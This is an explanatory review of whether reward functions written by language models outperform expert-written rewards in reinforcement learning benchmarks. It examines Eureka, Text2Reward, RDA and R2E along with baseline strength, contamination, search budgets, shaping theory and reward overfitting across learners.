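# Do rewards written by language models beat rewards written by experts? Baselines, contamination and fair comparison

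## How does a language model design a reward, and what does a comparison with a human's reward measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ (gamma) just below 1.

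Researchers have mostly written reward functions by hand, and simulated benchmark tasks usually come with one. Since 2023, a number of papers have reported that large language models can write reward functions that match or outperform these human-written ones. Interpreting such a result requires knowing why rewards are hard to write, how a language model writes them, and what measure is used to compare the two.

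### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward depends only on the outcome, such as 1 if the robot has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward specifies the task clearly but gives the agent no guidance until it succeeds by chance. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a sparse reward on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 3,000 episodes of training, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on a 5×5 grid but only 2.3% on an 8×8 grid.

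The usual remedy is a shaped reward, with extra terms that guide the learner before it reaches the outcome, such as a small bonus for picking up the key. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write such terms and revise them after short trial runs, success on the larger grid rose to 97.6%. The trial runs used up to 1,500 extra episodes. Shaping can also lower success, as it did on the smaller grid, where rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt reduced it to 85.3%.

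In a well-known failure from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress on the way. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The case raises two questions that Bahrpeyma separates. The first is whether a policy that is best under the shaped reward is still best for the original task. The second is whether the shaped reward makes the task easier to learn. There are theoretical answers to the first question for certain kinds of shaping, but much less theory on the second.

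### The reward design problem

If a reward is only a means of getting good behaviour, then something else has to define good behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this separation explicit. They distinguished the reward, which the agent learns from, from a fitness function, by which an outside judge scores the result. Later work on language models uses their idea in this form:

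R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy. F scores that policy. On a benchmark, F is the benchmark score, such as the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. E is the average over the randomness in training, since two runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

Singh and colleagues showed by experiment that the best reward for an agent can differ from the fitness function used to judge it. Their agent lived in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one at every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The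 best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. It penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored, and it beat every reward built from fitness alone. Only thirst penalties in a narrow range around 0.04, the difference between those two values, worked well. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

Singh and colleagues scored the agent over its whole life, including the time it spent learning. The papers on language models generally score only the policy that comes out of training. Both approaches judge a reward by the agent it trains, so the score doesn't depend on whether the reward looks sensible, the code is elegant, or an expert would have written something similar.

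A reward therefore can't be scored separately from the learner trained on it. The same reward may do well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, or even with the same algorithm under different settings. A strong enough learner can hide the differences between rewards altogether. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study that runs several reward-writing systems on shared code, used a modest learner on its robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward.

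### The search loop

Singh and colleagues could try every reward in their small space, but there are too many possible Python reward functions to try them all. Human designers therefore write one, train a policy, look at what it does and try again. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of responding researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error. Eureka, an early system of its kind, has a language model write and revise the reward. Most later systems follow the same loop, which we call a reward search.

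*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes one round of Eureka's search from an actual run, described below. The task is button-press, from Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks.

1. The language model read a description of the task and information about the environment, and wrote eight candidate reward functions. Systems of this kind often show the model the environment's source code, with the human-written reward taken out.
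2. The software checked that each candidate would run. In the study's main experiments this means that the code must parse, define a function of the expected form, avoid forbidden symbols and return finite numbers for one step of the simulation. All eight candidates passed.
3. A standard learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trained one policy under each candidate for a million steps. One complete training under one reward and one random seed is a policy-training run, and these runs take up most of the computing.
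4. The software scored each policy on the task. The best one succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%.
5. Eureka kept the reward behind the best policy and dropped the other seven.
6. The model received the winning code, with a record of how its separate terms had changed during training (one for reaching the button, one for pressing it, one for staying centred), and revised it for the next round.

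The eight rewards in step 4 all came from one model at one stage of one search, and all ran without error. Some of the spread in their results may be luck, since each reward had only one policy-training run. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reward from training luck. On the larger DoorKey grid, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across generated rewards, against 0.3 points across training seeds under one reward. On the continuous-control tasks they analysed, which are closer to button-press, training luck and unexplained variation mattered more than the choice of generated reward. A gap as wide as 89 points probably does reflect the rewards, but a single run each would not be enough to rank two candidates that finished close together.

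Systems differ in the information they use in step 4. Eureka runs a supervised search, which uses the benchmark score of every candidate to pick the winner. An unsupervised search has access to neither the benchmark score nor the reward the policy would have received under the human-written function. It needs another signal, such as a vision-language model that rates how far the policy got from images of it at work.

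Most of the rewards these searches produce are weighted sums of a few terms. Ma and colleagues print one for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. It adds 0.5 times a term for correct rotation and 0.3 times a term for having a fingertip near the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later rounds mainly tune the coefficients of such sums, which is probably why extra rounds bring smaller and smaller gains.

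### Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

One kind of shaping rules out the bicycle problem by construction. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives every state a number, for instance a higher number the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent with the discounted change in a potential, Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts it with direct shaping, which gives a reward equal to Φ at every step. An agent can therefore collect reward under direct shaping by standing near the goal, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for getting nearer and takes that reward back when it moves away. A rider who circles back to the starting point gains no net reward from potential-based shaping.

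Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last, because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s_0) is left, and no action can change that. Every policy's total then shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this condition on final states as the requirement for the guarantee to hold in episodes of finite length.

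The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called the Q-value, of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for these algorithms, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and raising the starting estimates for each state by Φ(s). A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. A good guess helps, but a poor one can leave the agent wandering. In the worst case, with starting estimates that are too low, the time it needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that a bad potential from a language model can slow learning without limit, although the optimal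 policies stay the same. Claims of faster training therefore need evidence from training runs even where the theorem applies.

The potential-based shaping theorem does not apply to most generated rewards. Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards are not constrained to the potential-based form and do not have the theorem's guarantee. They add that bonuses given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping, which adds to the task's reward, from methods that replace that reward, and puts generated reward programs in the second group. The theorem does not cover a replacement reward unless the designer explicitly ties it to the original. Exceptions include *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which uses a vision-language model to supply the potential, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement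 Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a shaping term of the same form to a sparse bonus for success.

Like rewards written by language models, human-written rewards often come with no proof that they preserve the task. Wang and colleagues note that most shaping in practice consists of rule-of-thumb bonuses for subgoals. A typical comparison therefore has to rely entirely on the measured scores of the trained policies.

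### What else can decide the comparison

A typical study trains policies under the generated reward and under the human-written reward, scores both sets of policies with the same F, and treats the reward with the higher score as the winner. The quality of the reward idea can produce a win, but so can four other factors.

The human-written reward used as a baseline is normally the one that came with the benchmark. Ma and colleagues treat such rewards as expert work because active researchers in the field wrote them for tasks they had designed themselves. But a task's designer may have stopped once the reward was good enough, and beating that reward is a smaller achievement than beating the best one an expert could write.

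The search budget, meaning the number of candidates tried and the training steps used to test them, can heavily favour one side. A search of five rounds with eight candidates each takes 40 policy-training runs, while the human-written reward enters as a single candidate. That reward probably also came from trial and error, but the comparison does not count or control for that effort. When candidates vary as widely as they do on button-press, picking the best of eight helps a great deal even if the average candidate is poor.

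Prior exposure to the answer is harder to detect. The reward code for many benchmarks is public, so a model's training data may include that code or something similar (contamination). The prompt can also contain information about the human-written reward (prompt leakage). In either case, the model may be reproducing or adapting an expert's reward when it seems to be inventing one.

The result also depends on how the trained policies are scored. In the simulated running tasks of the software library Gymnasium, the human-written reward increases with forward speed and subtracts a penalty for effort. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores the policies trained on those tasks only by the distance they cover. A generated reward that omits the effort penalty can therefore beat a human-written one whose author wanted the robot to move economically.

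## What exactly has been claimed, and on what evidence?

The best-known claim is that Eureka, according to its abstract, "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks" in a suite of 29, with an average improvement of 52%. Other papers make similar claims on other benchmarks, in words that range from "outperform" to "similar or better". What each claim means depends on the experiment behind it. Eureka deserves the closest look because later systems copy much of its design and use it as a baseline.

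### How the Eureka experiment worked

Ma and colleagues ran all 29 tasks in Isaac Gym, a simulator that speeds up training by running many copies of a task in parallel on graphics processors. Nine came with the simulator. They include balancing a pole on a cart, making a humanoid run and turning an object in a five-fingered robot hand. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands work together, for instance to throw an object from one to the other, open scissors or take the cap off a bottle.

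The language model was gpt-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its prompt contained general advice on writing rewards, a description of the task and the part of the task's source code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracted this code, which showed the available variables, such as the position of each fingertip, but not the human-written reward. The prompt contained no worked examples or template for the reward.

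Ma and colleagues used the benchmark's official task descriptions where they existed, but at least two of these were wrong. The description of DoorCloseInward asks for a closed door to be opened, and that of DoorOpenInward asks for an open door to be closed. The success tests match the task names instead, requiring a small distance between the door handles in the first task and a large one in the second. The model apparently started these tasks with instructions to do the opposite of what was scored, and only the scores of its first candidates could have corrected the error.

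Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and reported the best. Each search ran for five rounds of 16 candidates, with one policy-training run per candidate. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledge that they chose single runs to save computing and that this makes the scores noisier.

For the final comparison, they trained five new policies under the winning reward and five under each baseline. They measured the benchmark score, F, at ten fixed points during each run, then averaged the highest score from each of the five runs. This method ignores any decline late in training, but it was the same for every reward. Retraining made the comparison fairer, since a candidate that won its round through one lucky run would probably do worse over five new ones. The learning algorithm, PPO, also favoured the human-written rewards, because it kept the settings that the benchmarks' developers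 had tuned to make those rewards work well.

The first of the three baselines was the shaped reward shipped with each task. The second, labelled "Sparse" in the paper, trained the agent directly on F. That name fits the bimanual tasks, where F is mostly 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't fit several of the Isaac Gym tasks. The quadcopter's F is minus its current distance from the target, and the humanoid's is its progress since the previous step, so both give the agent information at every step. The human-normalised score places its zero at the Sparse baseline, so a score of 0 on such tasks can mean that a method did as well as training on the benchmark score itself, and not necessarily that it failed.

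The third baseline was an earlier system, Language to Rewards (L2R), by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023). In L2R, one language model describes the desired motion in a fixed template, and a second turns the description into calls to ready-made reward terms. Ma and colleagues built those terms to resemble parts of the human-written rewards, which gave L2R an advantage over Eureka. But all terms had equal weight, and L2R wrote 16 candidates per run without revising them. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as pole-balancing and much worse on complex ones. One L2R reward for the humanoid had a human-normalised score of 0.0.

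Eureka already led L2R after its first round, when both had tried 16 candidates, so the later rounds can't explain that lead. Ma and colleagues concede that a fair comparison is hard to define, because L2R needs manual engineering and it is unclear how much the baseline should get. Even a fair comparison with L2R would test free-form code against templates, so only the first baseline bears on the claim about experts.

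### What the 83% and the 52% count

The paper's results section makes a weaker claim than its abstract. It reports that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par to human level" on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 bimanual ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 82.8%, and no other number of tasks rounds to 83%. The abstract's 83% therefore counts the tasks on which Eureka did better than or as well as the human-written reward.

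The two statements could both be exactly right only if none of the 24 was a tie, which seems unlikely. On two of the Isaac Gym tasks, balancing a pole and keeping a ball on a table, F is how long the agent lasts. If the human-written reward already trains a policy that lasts the whole episode, a generated reward can equal it but not beat it. L2R, the weakest system in the comparison, did comparably well on these two tasks, which also suggests that they barely distinguish between rewards.

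The paper gives per-task results as bar charts and sets no margin for "on par", so the number of outright wins depends on how large a gap between two bars one accepts as a win. A few exact scores appear beside the reward code in the appendix, and these are clear wins. One generated reward for turning an object in the hand has a human-normalised score of 1.45, where 1 means equal to the human-written reward, and one for opening a drawer has 11.98. But Ma and colleagues chose these rewards as examples of superior designs, so they are not evidence about the close cases. The safe reading of the headline is "at least as good on 24 of 29 tasks, and worse on five", with the number of outright wins unknown but probably below 24. All five losses were on the bimanual tasks, where the generated rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 75% of tasks.

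The 52% is an average over all 29 tasks, and apparently corresponds to a mean human-normalised score of 1.52. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few scores like the 11.98 would otherwise have dominated. Even so, a few tasks at the upper limit can account for much of the gain, so the figure does not imply that a typical task improved by half.

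Ma and colleagues also tested whether the advantage could be due to chance, using the five final runs on each of the 20 bimanual tasks, or 100 runs per method. They computed 95% confidence intervals and concluded that Eureka's improvement was statistically significant. The intervals account for luck in training a policy under a given reward but not for luck in finding that reward, because each task contributes only one final Eureka reward. We therefore can't tell from these runs how often a new search would do as well.

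After the first round of search, Eureka's rewards were on average worse than the human-written ones on both benchmarks, and overtook them only in later rounds. The headline claim therefore applies to rewards selected through a long search guided by the benchmark score, not to rewards GPT-4 writes in a single attempt.

Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32 to test whether later rounds add anything beyond more attempts. Two rounds did better on both benchmarks, so revising a reward using feedback seems to help more than drawing new ones. They call this step "indispensable" for the final performance, but the test supports that only up to 32 candidates, because they did not test a single round of 80, the number a full search uses.

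### Eureka with parts removed or replaced

Between rounds, the model receives a record of how each reward term changed during training, which the paper calls reward reflection. When Ma and colleagues removed this record and left the model with only the values of F, the average human-normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger on tasks with many variables. They averaged this result over the independent searches but reported the best search in their other experiments, so the 28.6% can't be subtracted from the 52%. The drop still shows that the search depended on information about how a reward had failed as well as on the benchmark score.

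Eureka performed worse when Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, but they report that it still matched or exceeded the human-written reward on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. In the first version of the paper, they explain that they left out one of the nine tasks, in which a four-legged robot must follow a target velocity, because GPT-3.5 never produced reward code for it that would run, so "most" means most of the other eight. The search may be good enough to make up for a weaker model, as Ma and colleagues suggest, or the human-written rewards on these tasks may be fairly easy to match.

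In another experiment, Ma and colleagues used the human-written reward as the first candidate in the search. On every bimanual task they selected for this test, the resulting reward did better than both the human-written reward and ordinary Eureka. The largest improvement they report is on Kettle, a task where one hand holds a kettle, the other holds a bucket, and the spout must come close to the bucket. The success rate was 11% with the human-written reward and 91% after one round of revision.

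Part of that jump must reflect how badly the original worked. In the training run whose log the model received, success never rose above 1%. Ma and colleagues conclude more generally that experts usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. This is plausible for Kettle, since the revised reward started from the expert's choice of variables. On these tasks, the search also worked better with the expert's code than without it, so the experiment supports using the model to assist experts at least as much as using it to replace them.

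All of this took place in one simulator. As a check on generality, Ma and colleagues applied Eureka to the Humanoid task in OpenAI's Gym library, which uses a different physics engine, MuJoCo. The code there looks quite different, with 376 observation values in a single array and a long comment explaining them. They kept the prompt the same except for one formatting instruction. The policy trained under the Eureka reward reached a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward, which is 30% faster. This is one task, and the paper gives no spread across runs. Speed was also the only thing scored, so any saving of effort under the official reward did not count. (Eureka's most famous demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, had no human-written reward to compare against.)

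Ma and colleagues themselves found a case where the benchmark score and human judgement differed. They replaced the automatic feedback with a person's plain-language comments on the humanoid's gait, then showed videos to 20 students not involved in the research. A large majority preferred the resulting policy to the best one from the normal search, although it ran somewhat slower.

### Text2Reward

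Text2Reward appeared at about the same time as Eureka and states its main result more carefully, explicitly including ties. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, policies trained with generated rewards had success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of policies trained with expert-written rewards. Counted the same way, Text2Reward's share is 76% and Eureka's is 83%, but the tasks differ too much for the gap to be meaningful.

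The two systems also gave their models different help. In Text2Reward's few-shot setting, the prompt contains worked examples, including reward code written by experts. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy reliance on few-shot prompting and human feedback among the limits of early systems such as Text2Reward. Expert examples are a possible source of prompt leakage, so matching an expert with these examples is useful in practice but is weaker evidence that the model could have designed the reward unaided.

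Unlike Eureka, Text2Reward does not depend on an automatic search that selects rewards by their benchmark score, so its results are better evidence of what a model can write in one or a few attempts. Neither paper isolates the quality of the model's ideas, because Text2Reward adds expert examples and Eureka adds a long search.

### Reward Design Agent

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper that uses a stronger language model, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue that Eureka often completes a task in a way the instructions did not intend. In one task, a humanoid was supposed to walk behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead.

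Their system, RDA, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as a vision-language model. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards, each with a term for every subtask. RDA trains a policy with each candidate, then shows the model images from three of that policy's episodes. The model rates each subtask as failed, partly done or done, and explains why. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average rating and revises it, for a total of five rounds. In the package task, the model identified that the robot was leaning on the box with its torso, and rewrote the reward so that forward motion was rewarded only while both hands were touching the box.

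RDA picks the winner by ratings rather than by benchmark score, but its search is not fully unsupervised because it uses the benchmark's success test. The prompt includes the code for the success condition and asks for a large bonus when the agent meets it. In a printed reward for PlugCharger, a task in which a robot arm inserts a charger into a socket, this bonus has a weight of 8, and the next largest term has a weight of 2. The model then receives the value of every reward term along with the images, and these values can be used to determine whether the episodes under review were successes. In the package example, its output notes that the success term stayed at zero throughout the episode.

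Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a suite of robot-arm tasks, and four tasks from HumanoidBench in which a simulated humanoid must move objects with its whole body. They compared it with three baselines. "Human Dense" is the shaped reward supplied with each benchmark, "Human Sparse" is a reward given only for success, and the third is their own version of Eureka, which also used GPT-5 and had the same computing budget. They trained all policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), whereas the original Eureka study used PPO, and ran each task with three random seeds.

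On ManiSkill, the average success rate was 90% for RDA, 87% for Eureka, 74% for the human-written shaped rewards and 17% for the sparse ones. On HumanoidBench, RDA succeeded 42% of the time, Eureka slightly more often and the human-written rewards 8%. Both automatic systems therefore beat the human-written rewards shipped with the benchmarks on average. On ManiSkill, RDA's 16-point lead over those rewards is much larger than its 3-point lead over Eureka. RDA was the only method to solve PlugCharger.

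Some details of the set-up make the margin over the human-written rewards harder to interpret. RDA could start training a new candidate from the previous round's best policy, so its final policy could have had more training than a single run provides. Lee and colleagues tested this head start with Eureka on two tasks and found that success rose slightly, from 50% to 55%. They also limited training on HumanoidBench to 10 million steps per run, against 50 million on ManiSkill, because the HumanoidBench simulator is slow. The shipped rewards' 8% success rate there shows that they did badly with this learner and this budget, but they might do better with more training.

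The study's second measure is alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour follows the instruction. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, watched videos of each policy and graded them from 1 to 5. RDA averaged 0.95 on ManiSkill and 0.70 on HumanoidBench, compared with 0.87 and 0.47 for Eureka and 0.68 and 0.25 for the human-written shaped rewards. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. RDA worked from those instructions, but the people who wrote the benchmark's rewards never saw them, so a low grade for their rewards may only mean that they had a different idea of the task.

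Lee and colleagues say they divided the grades by five, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. Either the rule or the figure must be wrong, but the success rates do not depend on these grades.

Lee and colleagues call RDA's success rates "competitive with human-designed rewards" in the summary in the journal version. This is a weaker claim than the "substantially outperform" in their results section. They add that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks and that their main contribution is alignment. The comparison with experts was a by-product, which may be why they did not try to strengthen the human baseline.

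### The claims side by side

The table lists these claims and R2E's. R2E gives the language model separate roles for inventing, stabilising and recombining rewards. "Shipped" means the human-written reward is the one distributed with the benchmark.

| System | Language model | Tasks | Source of the human-written reward | What the search could see | Score | Headline against the human-written reward |
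|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4 | 9 Isaac Gym, 20 bimanual | Shipped | Benchmark score and values of each reward term | Human-normalised score; success rate | "Outperforms" on 83% of tasks (24 of 29, apparently including ties); 52% mean improvement |
| Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | 17 from ManiSkill2 and Meta-World | Expert-written code for the benchmark tasks | No automatic search by score; expert code as examples in the few-shot setting | Success rate and learning speed | Similar or better on 13 of 17 tasks |
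| RDA, Lee and colleagues | GPT-5 | 12 ManiSkill, 4 HumanoidBench | Shipped | Images, values of each reward term, code of the success condition | Success rate; alignment graded by GPT-4.1 | Success of 90% against 74% on ManiSkill, and 42% against 8% on HumanoidBench |
| R2E, Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 6 Isaac Gym, 8 bimanual | Shipped | Benchmark score | Task-specific score; success rate | Higher average score on all 6 Isaac Gym tasks; highest average success on all 8 bimanual tasks |

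## How strong are the human-written rewards used as the baseline?

In three of the four comparisons in the table, the human-written reward came with the benchmark. How much it means to beat such a reward depends on who wrote it, for what purpose, and how much they tuned it.

### Who wrote the shipped rewards, and why

Ma and colleagues argue that the rewards shipped with the benchmarks count as expert work because the researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the rewards. The Eureka study took its scoring rules from the benchmarks too, so the designers knew what a policy had to achieve. If one of their rewards works badly, it is probably not because they misunderstood the task.

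We can't tell how much effort went into a reward from who wrote it. Lee and colleagues describe their ManiSkill and HumanoidBench baselines only as hand-crafted rewards provided in the original benchmarks. That description doesn't include how many versions the designers tried or why they stopped.

Designers of the rewards that ship with benchmarks may have stopped tuning them early. Researchers use benchmarks mostly to compare learning algorithms, and for that a reward only has to make the task learnable. Once a standard algorithm makes good progress, the designer has little reason to keep tuning the reward to raise the success rate. A later study that scores rewards by success rate may therefore measure something the designer never tried to maximise.

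There is some direct evidence about when designers stop adjusting a reward, although it comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) draws on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. They described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications. In all eight cases, they started with a weighted sum of features, then changed the weights or the features by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. This is reasonable engineering, but it produces a reward that is good enough rather than the best available.

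Knox and colleagues also found that papers leave out much of the information needed to judge a reward. Only one of the ten papers they focused on fully described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of time step. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers for the missing details. Benchmarks with public code are better because anyone can read the reward, but the code shows only the final version, not how many attempts led to it.

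Ma and colleagues themselves suspect that human-written rewards are further from the best possible on harder tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better. They found that on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones and outperformed them, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and did much better. A low correlation alone does not show that the human-written reward is weak, since two quite different rewards can train equally good policies. But if they are right, the largest improvements come on the tasks where the baseline is weakest.

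The human-written rewards used on HumanoidBench may be a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues report that they "largely fail" there. For the package task, they write in their introduction that the human-written reward gets the humanoid to the box but not to complete the delivery, yet in the caption of the figure cited there, they write that this reward achieves task success. Either way, the human-written rewards are easy to beat because they succeed in 8% of episodes across the four tasks.

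### What experts report about their own rewards

The 92% figure quoted earlier comes from a survey of 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The practitioners worked at two US research universities and in the research divisions of two large companies. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 had refined their most recent one by trial and error.

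Ma and colleagues also cite the same paper for the figure that 89% of respondents consider their own rewards suboptimal, but Booth and colleagues do not report this. In the closest survey question, they asked respondents whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training the agent. Four of the 24 answered no, so at most 20, or 83%, could have answered yes.

The question also concerned problems that people found and tried to fix along the way, so the answers do not establish that the rewards they ended up with were poor. Its "yes" options described what the respondent did next, and respondents could choose more than one. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings for the same reason, and seven had closed a loophole that the agent was exploiting.

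Fifteen of the 24 respondents said they had used a reward written by someone else, for instance in a publication or shared code, when writing the first version of their own. If benchmark designers do the same, a benchmark's reward may contain terms and weights that its author took from another task and never reconsidered. But the sample is small, and the survey did not ask about benchmarks specifically.

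### What experts write under observation

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. All of them had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. They received $40 for taking part, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

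The task, called hungry-thirsty, was a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, and the agent's score was again the number of steps it spent without hunger. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and after drinking, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Food and water were in different corners, chosen at random for each new agent. Participants had to set only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

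Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward was valid. They computed the best policy under that reward and compared its score with the score of the best policy under the sparse reward, which the agent receives only when it is not hungry. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) specified the task incorrectly for at least one layout, even though the participants knew exactly how the agent would be scored.

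The main cause was that most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was a good state and gave it 0.3 even when the agent was hungry. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, because the agent receives the small reward at every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

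Almost everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn the task from the sparse reward. So experts sometimes add shaping that isn't needed, which can make the reward worse than the plain score.

These results show that people trained in the field can write unsound rewards, even for a very simple task. They are weaker evidence about the people who wrote Isaac Gym or ManiSkill, who presumably had far more than an hour and could test a reward over many training runs before publishing it. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. However, a robot-arm reward has many more than four terms, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

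### Rewards fitted to one learner

When designers refine a reward by trial and error, they usually test it with only one or a few learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues asked whether this can overfit the reward, so that it works well with the algorithm used to develop it but worse with others.

Their definition compares two rewards, r₁ and r₂. Let D₁ be the learning set-up in which the designer worked, that is, the algorithm, its settings and the environment, and let D be a wider range of set-ups. Write F(r, D) for the average score of policies trained with reward r under D. Then r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is some r₂ for which

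F(r₁, D₁) > F(r₂, D₁) but F(r₁, D) < F(r₂, D)

In other words, r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses elsewhere.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on the hungry-thirsty task with 5,196 different rewards. They chose each of a reward's four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, and dropped rewards that obviously favoured the wrong behaviour. For each reward, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes using Q-learning, a simple algorithm based on Q-values. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates.

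A second experiment varied the algorithm itself, comparing Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. Neural networks take much longer to train, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the observation study and valid for the easy layouts.

For each pair of set-ups, they ranked the rewards by score in each set-up and used Kendall's τ (tau) to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau equals 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

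| What changed between the two set-ups | Rewards compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
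| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two set-ups rank about 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Knowing which reward is better with one learner is therefore almost no help in predicting which is better with another. Even PPO and A2C, the two learners with the highest agreement, rank only about 62 pairs in 100 in the same order.

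Some individual rewards changed dramatically. One gave −1 for every state except being neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 further training runs, its average score had a 90% bound of 4,965 to 20,234 with a discount factor of 0.99, against 86,653 to 101,922 with 0.8. (Scores here are total steps without hunger over the whole of training.)

Another reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, the bounds were 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. The true gap is probably smaller than it first appeared, as expected for a case picked because it was extreme, but it is still large.

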